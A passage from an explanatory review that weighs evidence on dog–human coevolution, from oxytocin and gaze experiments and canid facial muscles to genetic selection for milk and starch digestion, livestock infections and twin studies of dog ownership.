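Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. Earlier research had found that women's oxytocin rose after time with their own dogs, while men's stayed level or fell. Kekecs and colleagues also found that women's oxytocin rose, whether their animal was a dog or a wolf, and that men's did not. If one picks a woman and a man at random from the experiment, the woman will have the larger rise 69 per cent of the time. If one picks a dog owner and a wolf owner, the dog owner will have the larger rise only 54 per cent of the time, close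 to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The difference between women and men had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If sex made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 5.4% of the time. The reanalysis therefore does not prove that the owners' sex produced the result, but the original design gives no good way to separate the effect of the owner's sex from that of the animal's species.

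The dogs and wolves had also grown up under different conditions, and the original team had checked for effects of early experience using different indicators in each species. The dog owners and wolf owners had different oxytocin levels before the session began. If the wolf owners' levels started near the top of their range, they had little room to rise, whatever the wolves did.

Kekecs and colleagues also objected to how Nagasawa's team tested for a species difference. The team had found a significant link between gaze and oxytocin in dogs but not in wolves. This does not show that the species differ, because a real link can easily go undetected in a sample of 11. When Kekecs and colleagues drew random samples of 11 from the dog data, where the link was present, 71 per cent of the samples did not show it. They also tested directly whether the link differed between the species, and found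 no significant difference in the owners or in the animals.

They calculated that a study would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the original team inferred. Because hand-reared wolves are scarce, they suggested measuring each of the 11 wolves and 11 dogs four times instead. They praised the experiment's originality. Their criticism leaves open whether owners and pet dogs raise each other's oxytocin, but it bears on whether wolves would do the same.

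### Learning, puppies and the dogs that looked away

In a commentary, Fiset and Plourde (2015) accepted that oxytocin sprayed into dogs' noses promotes gazing, but they thought it premature to conclude that the loop had coevolved. The dogs in the first experiment were all adults, and some may have learned over years of living with a person that looking at the owner brings a reward. Fiset and Plourde suggested repeating the experiment with puppies or following dogs as they grow up.

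They also wanted to know whether puppies and their mothers show the same rise in oxytocin when reunited. Dogs show affection to one another mainly in ways other than gazing, such as licking and tail-wagging. If the rise were the same, the hormone would be a response to a caregiver of any species, and there would be less reason to think that dogs had evolved a special response to people.

Another objection, from Fiset and Plourde, was that a coevolved loop should appear in all dogs, yet oxytocin did not rise in the short-gaze group. This is too strict, because evolved traits often vary within a species, and selection can only act on a trait that varies. But they were right to ask for an explanation. The team had not examined whether the two groups of dogs differed in when their owners acquired them, how well socialised they were, or how well they got on with their owners. If any of these explained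 the difference in gaze, it would point to experience.

They also learned from a news report that at least one member of the research group had taken part with his own two dogs. According to the paper, participants knew the procedure but not its purpose. Someone who knew the hypothesis might have unintentionally held a dog's gaze for longer, and it was unclear from the paper how many participants knew it.

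### Later tests with pet dogs

Nearly all earlier studies had reported that dogs' oxytocin rises after friendly contact with people, but two experiments published in 2019 did not find this rise. Powell, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions*, analysed 26 male dogs in Sydney. Each owner walked the dog for about 15 minutes on one day and spent 15 minutes at home petting, talking to or playing with it on another. The researchers measured oxytocin in the dog's urine before each session and about half an hour after it began.

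Neither activity significantly changed oxytocin levels. After the session at home, oxytocin rose on average by about 7 picograms per milligram of creatinine, a waste product used to correct for how dilute the urine is, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 41. The strength of the bond, as owners rated it in a questionnaire, made no difference either. Powell and colleagues suggested that earlier positive findings might partly reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more readily than null ones. They also pointed out weaknesses of their own test. They had studied only males, while earlier effects of the oxytocin spray had appeared only in females. They had also collected urine at the earliest time a change was likely to show up, and had not recorded how long the dogs gazed.

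Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, used more controls. They tested 20 women and their dogs in Vienna on several days, with a different 15-minute activity each time. In one condition the owner cuddled her dog. In another she stroked it with an artificial hand while facing away and wearing dark glasses, so that the dog had touch without company. In a third she ignored the dog and cuddled a furry toy dog. The table gives the number of dogs and owners whose urinary oxytocin rose by more than 10 per cent, which the researchers treated as more than normal variation.

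| Activity | Dogs with a rise | Owners with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Owner cuddled her own dog | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Owner stroked her dog with an artificial hand | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Owner cuddled a toy dog and ignored her own | 8 of 20 | 12 of 19 |
| Familiar person cuddled the dog | 5 of 20 | Not measured |
| Familiar person cuddled a toy dog | 4 of 20 | Not measured |
| Owner cuddled another familiar dog | Not measured | 10 of 20 |

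Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that no activity had a significant effect on oxytocin in either species. About as many owners had a rise after cuddling a toy as after cuddling their own dog, and about as many dogs had a rise when their owners ignored them as when their owners cuddled them. But the measurements were noisy. Before the sessions, owners' levels ranged from about 6 to 872 picograms per milligram of creatinine, and stored samples gave inconsistent values when the laboratory measured them again months later. Dogs also don't usually empty their bladders completely, so urine from before the session may have diluted any rise. The experiment is evidence against a large and dependable effect of cuddling, but it could have missed a modest one.

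### Wolves and dogs with the same upbringing

*Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) addressed the difference in upbringing. Staff at the Wolf Science Center in Austria had taken 10 wolves and 11 mongrel dogs from their mothers in the first week of life and raised them by hand, with people present day and night for the first four or five months. The animals then lived in small packs in outdoor enclosures and trained regularly with people.

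Each animal met two women at the enclosure fence on separate days, one who had helped raise it by hand and one who was merely familiar. For five minutes the animal could come to the fence for petting, and then it did a short training session for pieces of sausage. On another day it got the same amount of sausage from a keeper who did not touch or praise it. The researchers collected urine about 74 minutes after each test.

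Dogs spent 88 per cent of the time in contact with the woman who had raised them and 69 per cent with the other, familiar woman. Wolves spent 73 and 32 per cent, and three of the ten wolves never touched the familiar woman. The overall difference between the species in time spent in contact was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and wolves varied more from one to another. Contact had no detectable effect on oxytocin in either species. Both had higher oxytocin after time with the familiar woman than with the one who had raised them, and the highest levels came after they were given sausage without petting. In 102 pairs of urine samples from the women, being with a dog or a wolf showed no effect on oxytocin.

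The team then tested ten pet dogs with their owners and with a familiar person. More contact with the owner was associated with higher oxytocin in the dogs, but more contact with the familiar person was not. Wirobski and colleagues concluded that something about life as a pet, rather than domestication itself, accounts for the response. This fits Fiset and Plourde's earlier suggestion that dogs learn it.

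The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has some of the same problems as the 2015 experiment it was meant to correct. The researchers analysed pet dogs and pack dogs separately and found an effect in only one group, but didn't test whether the groups differed. Half of the pet dogs were neutered while the pack animals were not, and sex hormones can affect oxytocin. With only ten wolves, the study had less chance than the 2015 one of detecting a modest species difference. It also related oxytocin to touch, not gaze. Still, the wolves and dogs were much better matched, and the difference between them was smaller than the 2015 experiment had suggested.

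### Dog breeds closer to wolves

If the loop came from domestication itself, all kinds of dogs should have it. Shiba and some other Japanese breeds are genetically closer to wolves than most European breeds. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, repeated the spray experiment with 22 of these dogs, 18 of them Shiba. Each dog received oxytocin on one day and salt water on another, at least a month apart. After each treatment, it spent 30 minutes in a room with its owner and two strangers, who sat on chairs and could pet the dog only if it touched them first.

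The dogs looked at their owners longer than at the strangers, and the oxytocin spray made them look at their owners longer still. The spray didn't affect how long they touched people or stayed near them. After the oxytocin spray, oxytocin levels rose in female dogs and their owners, as in the earlier experiment. But how long a dog gazed did not significantly predict how much its owner's oxytocin rose. The dog's sex did, and so did touch, though contrary to expectation, owners whose dogs touched people longer had smaller rises.

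This matters because gaze is supposed to link the dog's oxytocin to the owner's. The spray may affect owners in some other way, such as through a change in the dog's behavior that the researchers did not measure. With so few pairs, the analysis may also have been too weak to detect an effect of gaze. The experiment included no wolves or European dogs, so it can't test the team's expectation that Japanese breeds fall between the two.

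In the 12 owners with usable recordings, the heart beat faster and its rhythm varied less when the dog had received oxytocin, which suggests arousal or tension rather than the calm and pleasure usually associated with bonding. In a commentary on the experiment, Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) asked whether the rise in oxytocin reflected reward or a kind of bonding under stress, since the two strangers made the situation more stressful for the dogs. A rise in oxytocin alone is therefore not good evidence that the dog or the owner is better off.

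Nagasawa and colleagues cite a study in which oxytocin made Border Collies look at people more than it did Siberian Huskies. People bred collies to work under close direction, while huskies work more independently. Some of dogs' attention to human faces may come from breeding for particular jobs, long after wolves had become dogs. People would still have caused that change, but it would tell us little about how the relationship began.

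### Measuring oxytocin

These studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. The 2015 and 2017 experiments used radioactively labeled oxytocin, while Powell, Marshall-Pescini, Wirobski and their colleagues used enzyme-based kits. Different kits can react to different substances that resemble oxytocin, and so give different values for the same sample. Researchers also don't know how closely oxytocin levels in urine or blood follow levels in the brain, where the hormone would have to act to affect a bond. An analysis that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite found that blood levels matched brain levels after people or animals received oxytocin, but not at rest.

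More recent work uses saliva, which is easier to collect at a chosen moment. *A Scoping Review on Salivary Oxytocin and Vasopressin Measurement in the Dog* (De Santis, Soncin and colleagues, 2025) found 16 studies of oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin in dogs' saliva. Average oxytocin ranged from about 100 to more than 3,000 picograms per millilitre across the studies, too wide a range to establish a normal level. Some commercial tests gave different results for the same samples. In one study, whether the result was significant depended on which antibody the researchers used.

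The saliva studies support part of the loop better than the urine studies do. Dogs' oxytocin rose in all three experiments that gave them 5 to 10 minutes of controlled, friendly contact. One of the three also compared dogs by temperament, and found that oxytocin fell in those that were reluctant to accept the sampling sponge or did not relax when stroked. But dogs' oxytocin also rose with people they did not know, so the response need not depend on a bond. Walking with the owner for 30 minutes or working as a therapy dog made no difference. The studies tested how petting affects dogs, but not whether a dog's gaze changes its owner or whether wolves would respond in the same way.

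### Eyebrows

Dogs may also have evolved a face that makes people respond to their gaze. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves. All the dogs had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, the levator anguli oculi medialis. The wolves had only a few muscle fibres in its place. Raising the inner eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and more like an infant's, and resembles an expression people make when sad.

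Kaminski and colleagues also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves while a stranger stood near them. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows more often than the wolves, and only dogs made the most intense version of the movement. In an earlier study by Waller and others, shelter dogs that made the movement more often were adopted sooner. Kaminski's team proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, probably without realising it.

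This looked like a heritable change caused by people, and stronger evidence of one than a difference in hormones. However, two studies in 2024 found the muscle in other wild canids. In *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, Cunningham and colleagues found it well developed in coyotes and suggested that the ancestors of all these animals had it and that grey wolves lost it. In *Adaptations to sociality in the mimetic and auricular musculature of the African wild dog*, Smith and colleagues reported well-developed eyebrow muscles in that species too. African wild dogs live in large cooperative packs and have never been domesticated, so domestication isn't needed to explain their eyebrow muscles.

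The muscle's significance for domestication now depends on when wolves lost it. If they lost it before dogs split from them, dogs must have regained it while living with people, and Kaminski and colleagues' proposal could still be right. If wolves lost it afterwards, dogs kept what their ancestors had. Dissecting more living wolves would not settle the question, because the wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct and muscle rarely survives in old remains. In either case, people may have preferred expressive dogs. But leaving a shelter sooner is not evidence that a dog has more descendants, especially where shelters neuter their dogs.

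### Who adapted to whom

If future experiments confirm the whole loop and show that wolves lack it, that would be evidence that dogs had evolved, but it would not show that people had. MacLean and Hare took the 2015 results as strong support for the loop, but in their title they described dogs as hijacking an existing human system. They wrote that the loop originally evolved to bond mothers and their children, and that dogs only had to look and act enough like infants to trigger it.

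An owner's oxytocin could rise every time a dog looked up, in every household, without the human species having changed because of dogs. Similarly, a reed warbler feeds the cuckoo chick in its nest because the chick's gape and calls trigger an urge that evolved for feeding warbler chicks. The cuckoo has adapted to the warbler, but the warbler's response to those signals need not have changed.

The comparison with cuckoos does not imply that dogs are parasites. Hijacking describes only how the dog gets its care, and people may gain a great deal from a dog they are fond of, whereas a warbler loses its brood to the cuckoo. Hijacking also doesn't rule out later human evolution. Some birds that cuckoos exploit have evolved to recognise and throw out the eggs, and people could likewise have become more responsive to dogs, or less, once dogs were common.

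Brain scans roughly fit the hijack account, in which dogs set off part of a response that people evolved for their children, but they do not prove it. The review *Pet Face* describes an experiment in which women looked at photographs of their own child and their own dog during a brain scan. Both photographs activated areas involved in emotion, reward and affiliation. Only the child's photograph activated certain other reward areas that matter in romantic love and the bond between mother and infant. The dog's photograph produced more activity than the child's in areas that process faces.

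*Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs*, a 2024 review, describes the human–dog bond as greatly resembling the bond between mother and infant. A closer resemblance gives less reason to suppose that people evolved anything new for dogs. The resemblance also fits Serpell's view that pet-keeping grew out of caring for children.

These experiments could not have detected an adaptation in people, because none compared populations with different histories of living with dogs. They varied the animal, the breed, the upbringing or the dose, and their human participants were owners, animal trainers, researchers and students. Researchers looking for such an adaptation have to study human genes instead.

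"Coevolution" in the title of the 2015 paper therefore goes beyond what its experiments tested. The claim in the summary is only that the loop may have supported coevolution. MacLean and Hare call the hormonal processes bidirectional, which is accurate for an owner and a dog in a room together but should not be read as a statement about the two species' history.

### Robot dogs

If dogs bond with people by triggering an old parental response, other things that share no evolutionary past with us might trigger it too. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, compared dogs with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. AIBO responds to faces, voices and touch, fetches, wags its tail, and adapts its behaviour to its surroundings through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

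Nineteen female students at Auburn University in Alabama had 12 sessions with a dog and 12 with an AIBO, in random order. Each set of sessions took a month, at three a week, and the women petted their partner, played with it and gave it commands. The dogs were Labradors that the university had bred and trained to detect odours, and none belonged to a participant. The researchers measured oxytocin in the women's urine before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions. They also asked the women how attached they were to each partner and how they compared dogs with robots as companions.

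Over the month, the change in oxytocin during a session trended upwards with the dogs and downwards with the robots, and the two trends differed significantly (p = 0.002). This hormone result is suggestive at best, because the dog and robot sessions did not differ significantly at any single point. The smallest p-value was 0.064, at the end, and each of these comparisons used complete data from only eight or nine women. The order of partners also mattered, as women who began with a dog had larger rises overall.

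The women's own reports were clearer. They said they were about one standard deviation more attached to the dogs than to the robots, although a fuller statistical model that also included personality and order found no significant effect. In 79 per cent of the 38 answers collected, the women said a robot could not be as good a companion as a dog. They credited dogs with emotions, personality and a will of their own, and thought robots were cheaper and easier to keep.

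This does not show that people evolved to bond with dogs. The dog and the robot differed in warmth, fur, smell, movement and much else besides evolutionary history, and most of the women were probably already used to dogs. A better test would compare dogs with another living animal that was raised in the same way but did not evolve alongside people. The result is also at most weak evidence against the hijack account, because a robot may give too few of the right signals. An earlier study that Klumpe and colleagues cite found higher oxytocin in people who had lived with a companion robot for more than two months than in people without one. People also become attached to chatbots, which have no face to look into.

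The experiment does show a difference in control. One participant objected that with robots "the human is mainly controlling the robot, which is not genuine". Each AIBO adapted to the woman it was with, and the researchers erased its learning before it met the next woman.

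## Genetic change in people and in their animals

Genomes can show whether animals have changed the human species, which the hormone experiments could not. A variant, one of the alternative forms of a piece of DNA, becomes more common if its carriers have more surviving children, and it leaves traces in the genome as it spreads. Geneticists have found several variants that spread among farmers and herders because of what these people ate or, probably, the infections they caught, but they have not traced the spread of any variant to dogs.

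### How fast a useful variant spreads

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Suppose a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies in a population, and each copy raises its carrier's expected number of surviving children by 2 per cent. The ratio of copies with the variant to copies without it then grows by about 2 per cent in each generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when the variant makes up half of all copies, so it has to grow 99-fold:

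generations needed ≈ ln(99) / 0.02 ≈ 4.6 / 0.02 ≈ 230

With 28-year generations, that takes people about 6,400 years. Assuming four-year generations, a figure not measured from ancient dogs, it takes dogs about 900 years. Dogs therefore change about seven times as fast as people under equal selection pressure.

Humans probably also exerted stronger selection on dogs than dogs did on humans. People could kill or drive away a dog that bit a child, and later they chose which dogs bred, while dogs had no similar control over which people had children.

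The same calculation gives a rough idea of what could have happened since people began living with dogs. The Pınarbaşı puppy died about 15,800 years ago, or roughly 560 human generations. To rise in frequency from 1 to 50 per cent in that time, a human variant would need an advantage of about 0.8 per cent per copy, and a dog variant only about 0.12 per cent. Living with dogs could have slightly favoured some human variants without making any of them common yet.

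The formula leaves out chance, which eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. It also assumes that a second copy of the variant helps as much as the first. If one copy gives the whole benefit, the rise takes about 280 generations instead of 230.

### Looking for selection in a genome

Chromosomes pass from parent to child in long stretches, so a variant that spreads quickly carries the surrounding DNA with it. Many individuals then share the same stretch, and that part of the genome varies unusually little. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. In a selection scan, they divide the genome into short windows and look for signs of a sweep in each one.

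Freedman, Schweizer and colleagues (2016), in *Demographically-Based Evaluation of Genomic Regions under Selection in Domestic Dogs*, scanned the genomes of two dogs (a Basenji and a dingo), three wolves and a golden jackal. They measured three things in each of 195,998 overlapping windows of 100,000 DNA letters: how much less genetic variation the dogs had than the wolves, how much the two groups differed in which variants they carried, and whether the dogs had an unusual balance of rare and common variants.

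A population can lose variation without selection. When a few animals start a new population, long stretches of their DNA become common because there were so few founders. Freedman and colleagues had earlier estimated that the dog's breeding population shrank more than 16-fold during domestication. They therefore simulated 200,000 windows with that history and no selection, and kept only the real windows that stood out against the simulated ones. This left 349 regions.

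Earlier scans had usually taken the most extreme windows, such as the top 1 per cent, but every genome has a top 1 per cent, whether or not selection has acted on it. When Freedman and colleagues applied this method to their own data, they found 309 regions, 60 per cent of which did not overlap with any of the 349. Only 53 of the 349 had appeared in previous studies of dogs. In *Comparison of village dog and wolf genomes*, Pendleton, Shen and colleagues (2018) compared 43 village dogs with 10 wolves and listed 246 candidate regions. Using village dogs avoids confusing domestication with the recent creation of breeds. A gene's place on one of these lists is a reason to investigate it further, but not proof that selection favoured it.

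Two species can also undergo selection on the same gene because they share an environment. In Tibet, people and dogs both have altered forms of *EPAS1*, a gene that helps regulate the body's response to low oxygen. According to *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* (Smith, 2026), people acquired theirs by interbreeding with Denisovans, an extinct human group, and dogs acquired theirs from grey wolves already living at high altitude. Other domestic mammals on the plateau also show selection at this gene. Thin air is enough to explain the selection in all these species, and Tibetans would have needed the adaptation even if they had never kept dogs.

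### Milk

Lactase persistence is the best-documented case of people evolving because of a custom that involved animals. Human infants, like those of other mammals, make lactase, an enzyme that splits lactose, the main sugar in milk. Most people make much less of it after early childhood. Undigested lactose then passes into the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea.

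Most adults in Europe who can digest lactose can do so because of one changed DNA letter about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that the change keeps lactase production from falling after weaning, and that a single copy is enough. Arab and African populations have other variants in the same region with the same effect, so the trait evolved more than once.

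Dairying came before the genetic change. Itan, Powell and colleagues noted in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (2009) that the European variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe and would probably have given no advantage without a supply of fresh milk. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), Evershed and colleagues compiled 6,899 animal fat residues from broken pots at 554 sites. Milk fat from cattle, sheep and goats differs from their body fat in its carbon isotopes, so the residues show which pots had held milk.

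People in much of Europe were using milk from the time farming arrived. In a study of DNA from 1,786 ancient people, the earliest carrier of the variant that lets adults digest lactose lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant was not at all common until about 2000 BC. For thousands of years, then, most people who used milk could not fully digest it as adults. They could still have eaten a good deal of it as yogurt or cheese. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* describes how fermentation lowers the lactose in milk and how cheesemakers remove it with the whey.

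### Why the milk variant spread

Evershed and colleagues found that milk use explained the variant's rise no better than a constant selection pressure everywhere. They were testing part of the familiar explanation, which is that people who could digest milk got more food from it and so kept more dairy animals, which favoured the variant further. If the extra food drove selection, the variant should have risen fastest where and when people used the most milk. They estimated the constant pressure at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation of 28 years, a little weaker than in the worked example. At that rate, the variant would take roughly 7,600 to 11,700 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent.

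They also looked at about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among these people, 92 per cent of those without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93 per cent of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had. If milk does so little harm to healthy adults who lack the variant, it is hard to explain why the variant spread so fast.

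Evershed and colleagues proposed that the harm came when people were already malnourished or ill. During a famine they would have eaten whatever was left, including fresh milk, and diarrhoea that is merely unpleasant for a well-fed adult can kill someone who is badly malnourished. Infections could have had a similar effect, because people already losing fluid would lose more if they drank milk they couldn't digest. The team used swings in population size to represent famine and settlement density to represent exposure to infection. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

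These ratios only show that the two models fit better than constant selection. Both measures are also indirect, because the team derived them from the number of radiocarbon dates in each place and period. A survey of well-fed British adults also can't directly test what happened in a prehistoric famine.

A rival explanation is that milk gave people calcium where weak sunlight left them short of vitamin D, which the body needs to absorb it. The amount of sunlight also explained the variant's rise better than constant selection did, though Evershed and colleagues point out that sunlight varies with latitude and so may be a proxy for other factors, such as where the variant first arose. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* supports the calcium explanation with signs of selection, in the same period, on genes connected with vitamin D and pale skin. The explanation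 fits Africa and the Middle East less well, because sunlight is plentiful there and related variants were also strongly favoured. Dairying also did not spread the trait everywhere. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe, where people drink a lot of milk but lactose tolerance has never been common.

The cause of selection is still disputed, but all these explanations depend on people having milk from their animals. Lactase persistence is therefore a good example of gene–culture coevolution. It is a weaker example of coevolution between people and cattle, because early farmers could have milked cows, sheep or goats that had not yet evolved to give more milk. People adapted to their own practice of drinking another animal's milk as adults.

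Dairying also seems to have changed dogs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Whole-Genome Sequencing Reveals Lactase Persistence Adaptation in European Dogs*, compared 242 European dogs with 38 dogs from South-East Asia and 41 grey wolves. They found that nearly all European and Middle Eastern dogs now carry a variant that raises the activity of the lactase gene. They estimated that selection for it began less than about 6,500 years ago, after dairying was well established in central Europe. Dogs and people in Europe therefore both adapted to milk from a third species.

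### Starch

Starch raises the same problem. Humans have three neighbouring genes for amylase, the enzyme that digests starch. According to *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (2024), *AMY1* is active only in the salivary glands, and *AMY2A* and *AMY2B* only in the pancreas. People differ in how many copies they have of each, and more copies generally mean more enzyme. Dogs have more copies of *AMY2B* than wolves do. In both humans and dogs, the number of copies tends to follow diet. Smith reports that farming peoples have more copies of *AMY1* on average than foragers or herders, and that dogs from the Arctic, where there is little starch to eat, have fewer copies of *AMY2B* than dogs from farming regions.

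The extra amylase gene copies in humans are much older than dogs or farming. *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health* gives estimates of 800,000 to 200,000 years ago for the first duplication. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* used 480 modern genomes to identify an early sweep in our lineage that replaced a single copy of *AMY1* with several. Some populations later lost copies. In north-east Siberia, where people traditionally ate little starch, 52 per cent of chromosomes lack *AMY2A*, and these usually have few copies of *AMY1* too.

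Farming may still have affected which versions became common. Recent large studies found that *AMY1* copy numbers mainly rose after farming began, but *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* questions how widely this holds, because those studies had few good ancient genomes from East Asia. Two ancient people from Japan had about nine and ten copies, more than many East Asians today, and the evidence suggests high copy numbers were present there before rice farming spread. An early European hunter-gatherer had about five copies.

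These findings partly settle the disagreement between specialists over whether amylase shows people adapting to crops. The duplications could not have been a response to farming, but farming could have favoured people who already had more copies. These claims are compatible, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence against the other. Smith urges caution about both because amylase also has roles in the stress response and in several tissues unconnected with digestion, so selection may not have been about starch alone.

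Extra amylase copies also arose separately in mice, rats and pigs. Mice and rats ate people's food without anyone wanting them to, so extra copies alone are not evidence of a partnership. Smith describes evidence that the dog's *AMY2B* duplications came from interbreeding with African wolves or an unidentified canid. Dog droppings from Bronze Age Italy show that dogs there did not yet have the extra copies, but their gut bacteria made large amounts of amylase. Dogs may have begun eating starch with the help of bacteria, before selection acted on their own genes.

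### Infections from livestock

Animals could also have changed people by making them ill. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched ancient DNA from 1,313 people, spanning about 37,000 years, for fragments of microbes and checked that the fragments had the chemical damage typical of old DNA. They found 3,384 matches to microbes that cause disease in people. Zoonoses, infections that people catch from animals, appeared only from about 6,500 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago, as herding became widespread.

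The first such infections probably happened before these dates. Bones and teeth mostly preserve evidence of microbes that were abundant in the blood when a person died. The method missed RNA viruses, such as measles, and could not reliably identify brucellosis, which people catch from cattle, sheep and goats. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes a sheep that had a *Brucella* infection about 8,000 years ago, well before the earliest zoonoses in the human remains. Not every early case came from livestock. One of the oldest was in a Danish hunter-gatherer who lived about 6,400 years ago and had *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a gut bacterium that wild boar and deer carry as well as cattle and sheep.

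To find out which animals infected people, researchers also need evidence from the animals. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* reports traces of 29 microbes in 346 bones and teeth from domestic and wild animals at 34 Eurasian sites. The team confirmed the age of only two of the microbial species by placing them in a family tree of related strains, so it is still early to say which infections came from which herd.

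Earlier research found that certain variants of immune genes, which affect the risk of multiple sclerosis today, spread among herders on the Eurasian steppe about 5,000 years ago. Sikora and colleagues think that infections were a likely cause, and that herders who had gained some resistance may then have carried diseases into Europe, where the existing population had less resistance. This explanation fits the dates, but they did not link any particular microbe to a particular variant. The steppe herders also differed from other people in diet, ancestry and how far they travelled.

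If they are right, people and microbes adapted to each other, and many of the microbes came from livestock. An animal can change a human population in this way without changing much itself, and without anyone but the microbe gaining from the relationship.

### Parallel genes in dogs and people

The best-known genetic claim about dogs and people came from Wang and colleagues in 2013. Lee (2013) reported in *Dog and Human Genomes Evolved Together* that the team sequenced four grey wolves from Russia and China, three Chinese street dogs and three dogs of recognised breeds, then compared the genes that selection had favoured in dogs with those it had favoured in people. Both lists included genes for processing cholesterol, genes for transporting brain chemicals such as serotonin, and genes connected with cancer.

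Wang and colleagues thought that dogs and people had adapted to the same surroundings, and suggested crowded living conditions as a possible cause. If so, dogs and people in general would be much like Tibetans and their dogs, which both adapted to thin air. The headline that dog and human genomes "evolved together" could easily suggest something different, that each species changed the other.

Crowding can't explain how wolves became dogs. Wang and colleagues thought that dogs diverged from wolves about 32,000 years ago, during the last Ice Age, when people lived in small bands spread thinly over the land. Crowding could have affected both people and dogs only much later, when people lived in larger settlements.

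The overlap is also hard to interpret. If a scan picked out 300 of about 20,000 genes in each species, two such lists drawn at random would share four or five genes, and lists that contain many errors will share some by accident. Broad categories, such as genes active in the brain, will overlap even more often because they contain so many genes. Freedman and colleagues later found that two ways of scanning the same dog genomes gave largely different lists, which makes a match between a dog list and a human list weaker evidence. Robert Wayne, an evolutionary biologist who supplied some of the reference data, told Lee in an interview that without similar comparisons for goats or horses, nobody could tell whether the parallel was special to dogs.

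More recent supporters of the idea have been careful about the cause. In *Convergent evolution of dogs and humans*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute the similarities between the species to shared surroundings and diet, and leave identifying the key genes to future research. They also draw on the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive people, and so came to resemble domestic animals in some ways. According to Smith, critics say that this hypothesis lacks evidence and clarity. Even if it is correct, the selection came from other people, so dogs are a useful comparison but not the cause.

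### Searching for a human variant that spread because of dogs

No published study appears to have identified a human gene variant that spread because people lived with dogs. The closest research concerns why some people keep dogs and others don't. In *Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership*, Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2019) matched the Swedish Twin Registry with Sweden's dog registers to find out which of 85,542 twins owned a dog. Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than other twins in whether they own a dog, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then genes probably influence dog ownership.

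When one identical twin sister owned a dog, the other did too in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for non-identical twin sisters. Fall and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for 57 per cent of the variation in dog ownership among women and 51 per cent among men.

These figures describe differences among Swedes in the early twenty-first century and do not show that people evolved to live with dogs. The genes involved may affect something more general, such as personality or health, that makes a person more likely to buy a dog. Fall and colleagues say that their findings give no firm evidence of past selection for dog ownership. They add that strong selection tends to remove genetic differences in a trait, as the favoured variants become universal, so a high figure would, if anything, suggest that selection had been weak.

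They suggest that researchers identify the variants involved, then look for them in ancient DNA and in populations with different histories of depending on dogs. The search would be hard because a weak advantage could have left most variants rare. Australia is a poor place to look, although it is promising for studying how dogs changed customs, because dingoes arrived only a little over 3,000 years ago. In that time, about 115 human generations, a variant would have needed an advantage of about 4 per cent per copy to rise in frequency from 1 to 50 per cent. The lack of a known variant is therefore weak evidence that dogs had no genetic effect on people. It is better evidence against an effect as large as that of drinking milk, which stands out in the many scans of human genomes for strong selection.

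### Adaptation without regard

Lactase persistence also shows that human genetic change implies little about how people treat animals. Archaeologists infer early dairying in south-west Asia partly from the ages at which sheep and goats died, because herders who want milk kill their animals at different ages from herders who want meat. The herders decided when those animals died, and the herders' descendants evolved to make better use of the milk. The variant spread because it helped people survive, and it would have spread just as fast whether the animals lived well or badly.

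If someone found a human gene that had spread because of dogs, it would show that people had changed, but not whether dogs had gained or who controlled the terms of the relationship. The same is true of adaptation to a crop or an infection. Nobody would infer from an immune variant that herders had taken a bacterium's interests into account. People could also treat a dog with great care without any genetic change, as whoever nursed the sick puppy at Bonn-Oberkassel presumably did.

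## What people and dogs gain and lose: cross-cultural and field studies

People and dogs can benefit each other without either species evolving in response. A family may eat more meat because its dog finds game, and the dog may eat better because the family feeds it. Their relationship is a mutualism only if both also gain fitness overall. Fitness is hard to measure because surviving descendants are hard to count, so researchers have mostly measured what people and dogs give each other, such as meat, warnings, food and care, and some of the harm they do.

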